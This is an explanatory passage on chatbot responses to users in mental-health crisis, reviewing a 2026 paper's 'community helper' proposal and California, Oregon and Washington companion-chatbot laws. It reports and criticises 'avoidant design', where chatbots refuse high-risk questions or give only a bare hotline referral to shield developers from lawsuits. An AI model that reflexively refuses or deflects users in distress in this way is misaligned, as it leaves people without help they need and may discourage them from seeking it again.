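*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, March 2026) argues that some developers design crisis replies to protect themselves from lawsuits. Their chatbots readily answer low-risk questions, such as how to feel less sad, but respond to high-risk ones with a refusal or a standard hotline referral. The researchers call this "avoidant design" and consider it unacceptable. For example, a teenager who describes their distress for the first time may feel dismissed and not try again.

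A company may fear a lawsuit over a missed case but lose almost nothing when it sends a needless referral. Under the threshold formula, it will then choose a much lower threshold than would be best for its users.

The researchers propose modelling chatbots on "community helpers", such as teachers and religious leaders with the gatekeeper training described earlier. A chatbot would ask directly about risk and respond in proportion to it. It would keep talking while making a referral and look for next steps the user could manage, such as rehearsing a call to a crisis line. It would explain that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. The proposal is for adults and older adolescents.

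The paper argues for its proposal but doesn't test a chatbot built this way, and it offers no direct evidence of companies' motives. Its description of avoidant chatbots seems less accurate for recent models, since most of the models in Nepal and colleagues' study offered to keep talking. But they rarely asked what was stopping people from getting help, which is an important part of the proposal.

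The proposal could go wrong in several ways. Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that makes people feel understood could also make them depend on it. They also give the example of a chatbot that has played a zany alien friend for months. Suddenly changing to a serious helper could be jarring, but handling a crisis in character would be just as inappropriate.

Their most contentious idea is a legal "safe harbour", which would protect developers from liability if they showed that their product followed agreed guidelines. This could make companies more willing to let a chatbot discuss suicide. But a chatbot could follow every guideline and still miss someone's indirect remarks, and the family might then be unable to sue. Independent audits, which the researchers also want, would reduce this risk only if the auditors tested difficult conversations. Seven of the 14 authors work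 or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and could benefit from such protection. The paper discloses these ties. They don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason for people without such ties to write the guidelines.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets minimum safety requirements for companion chatbots. An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service. It must also publish the protocol and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

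The law doesn't specify how many at-risk users a chatbot has to detect, and it doesn't define suicidal ideation. The student's wish not to wake up probably counts as suicidal ideation, but "I'm drowning" on its own probably doesn't. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from answering the user's question as well as giving a referral.

But it does little to discourage needless referrals. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, but not how many were unnecessary. They must also report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious company could take this wording as a reason to avoid the subject, including asking users directly about suicidal thoughts, which might help.

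In September 2026, California passed a second law, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It adds duties for operators that allow children to use their chatbots, most of which apply from July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less strict than that. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It can't notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. After a death or serious self-harm that the operator knows resulted from conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable.

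This is a simple form of graded response, with a referral for any child who needs one and a stronger step for an imminent threat. Oregon's law goes further by requiring operators to use clinical best practice to decide what more a chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). The law doesn't define that extra help, so a company could comply with anything from a second question to a call from a counsellor. Washington's law requires "reasonable methods" of detection and also covers eating disorders. Both laws take effect in January 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states that had passed such laws by mid-2026.

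### Does the law reach replies on social media?

SB 243 covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes some tools, such as bots used only for customer service. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature contrasted companion apps with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. But *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

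| Where the model is used | Does SB 243 probably apply? |
|---|---|
| Private chat inside a social media app | Yes, if the chatbot can sustain a relationship with the user |
| Automated account that replies in a thread | Unclear |
| Reply that a person drafts with a chatbot | Perhaps to the drafting chat, but not to the published reply |
| Classifier that only scores posts | No, because it doesn't converse with anyone |

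The automated account is the hardest case. A program that answers one post and never returns doesn't sustain a relationship with the writer, but the same model might also chat privately with users and remember what they said, as a companion would. A court's decision could depend on whether it considers only the single reply or everything the system can do. It is also unclear whether someone who posted to other people and got an uninvited reply from a bot counts as a "user".

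Oregon's definition is narrower, covering only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustain a personal dialogue, so the law is unlikely to cover an account that replies once. If such an account replies to a post expressing suicidal thoughts, the company may have no duty under these laws to include a crisis contact, even though its chatbot would have to provide one in a private conversation.
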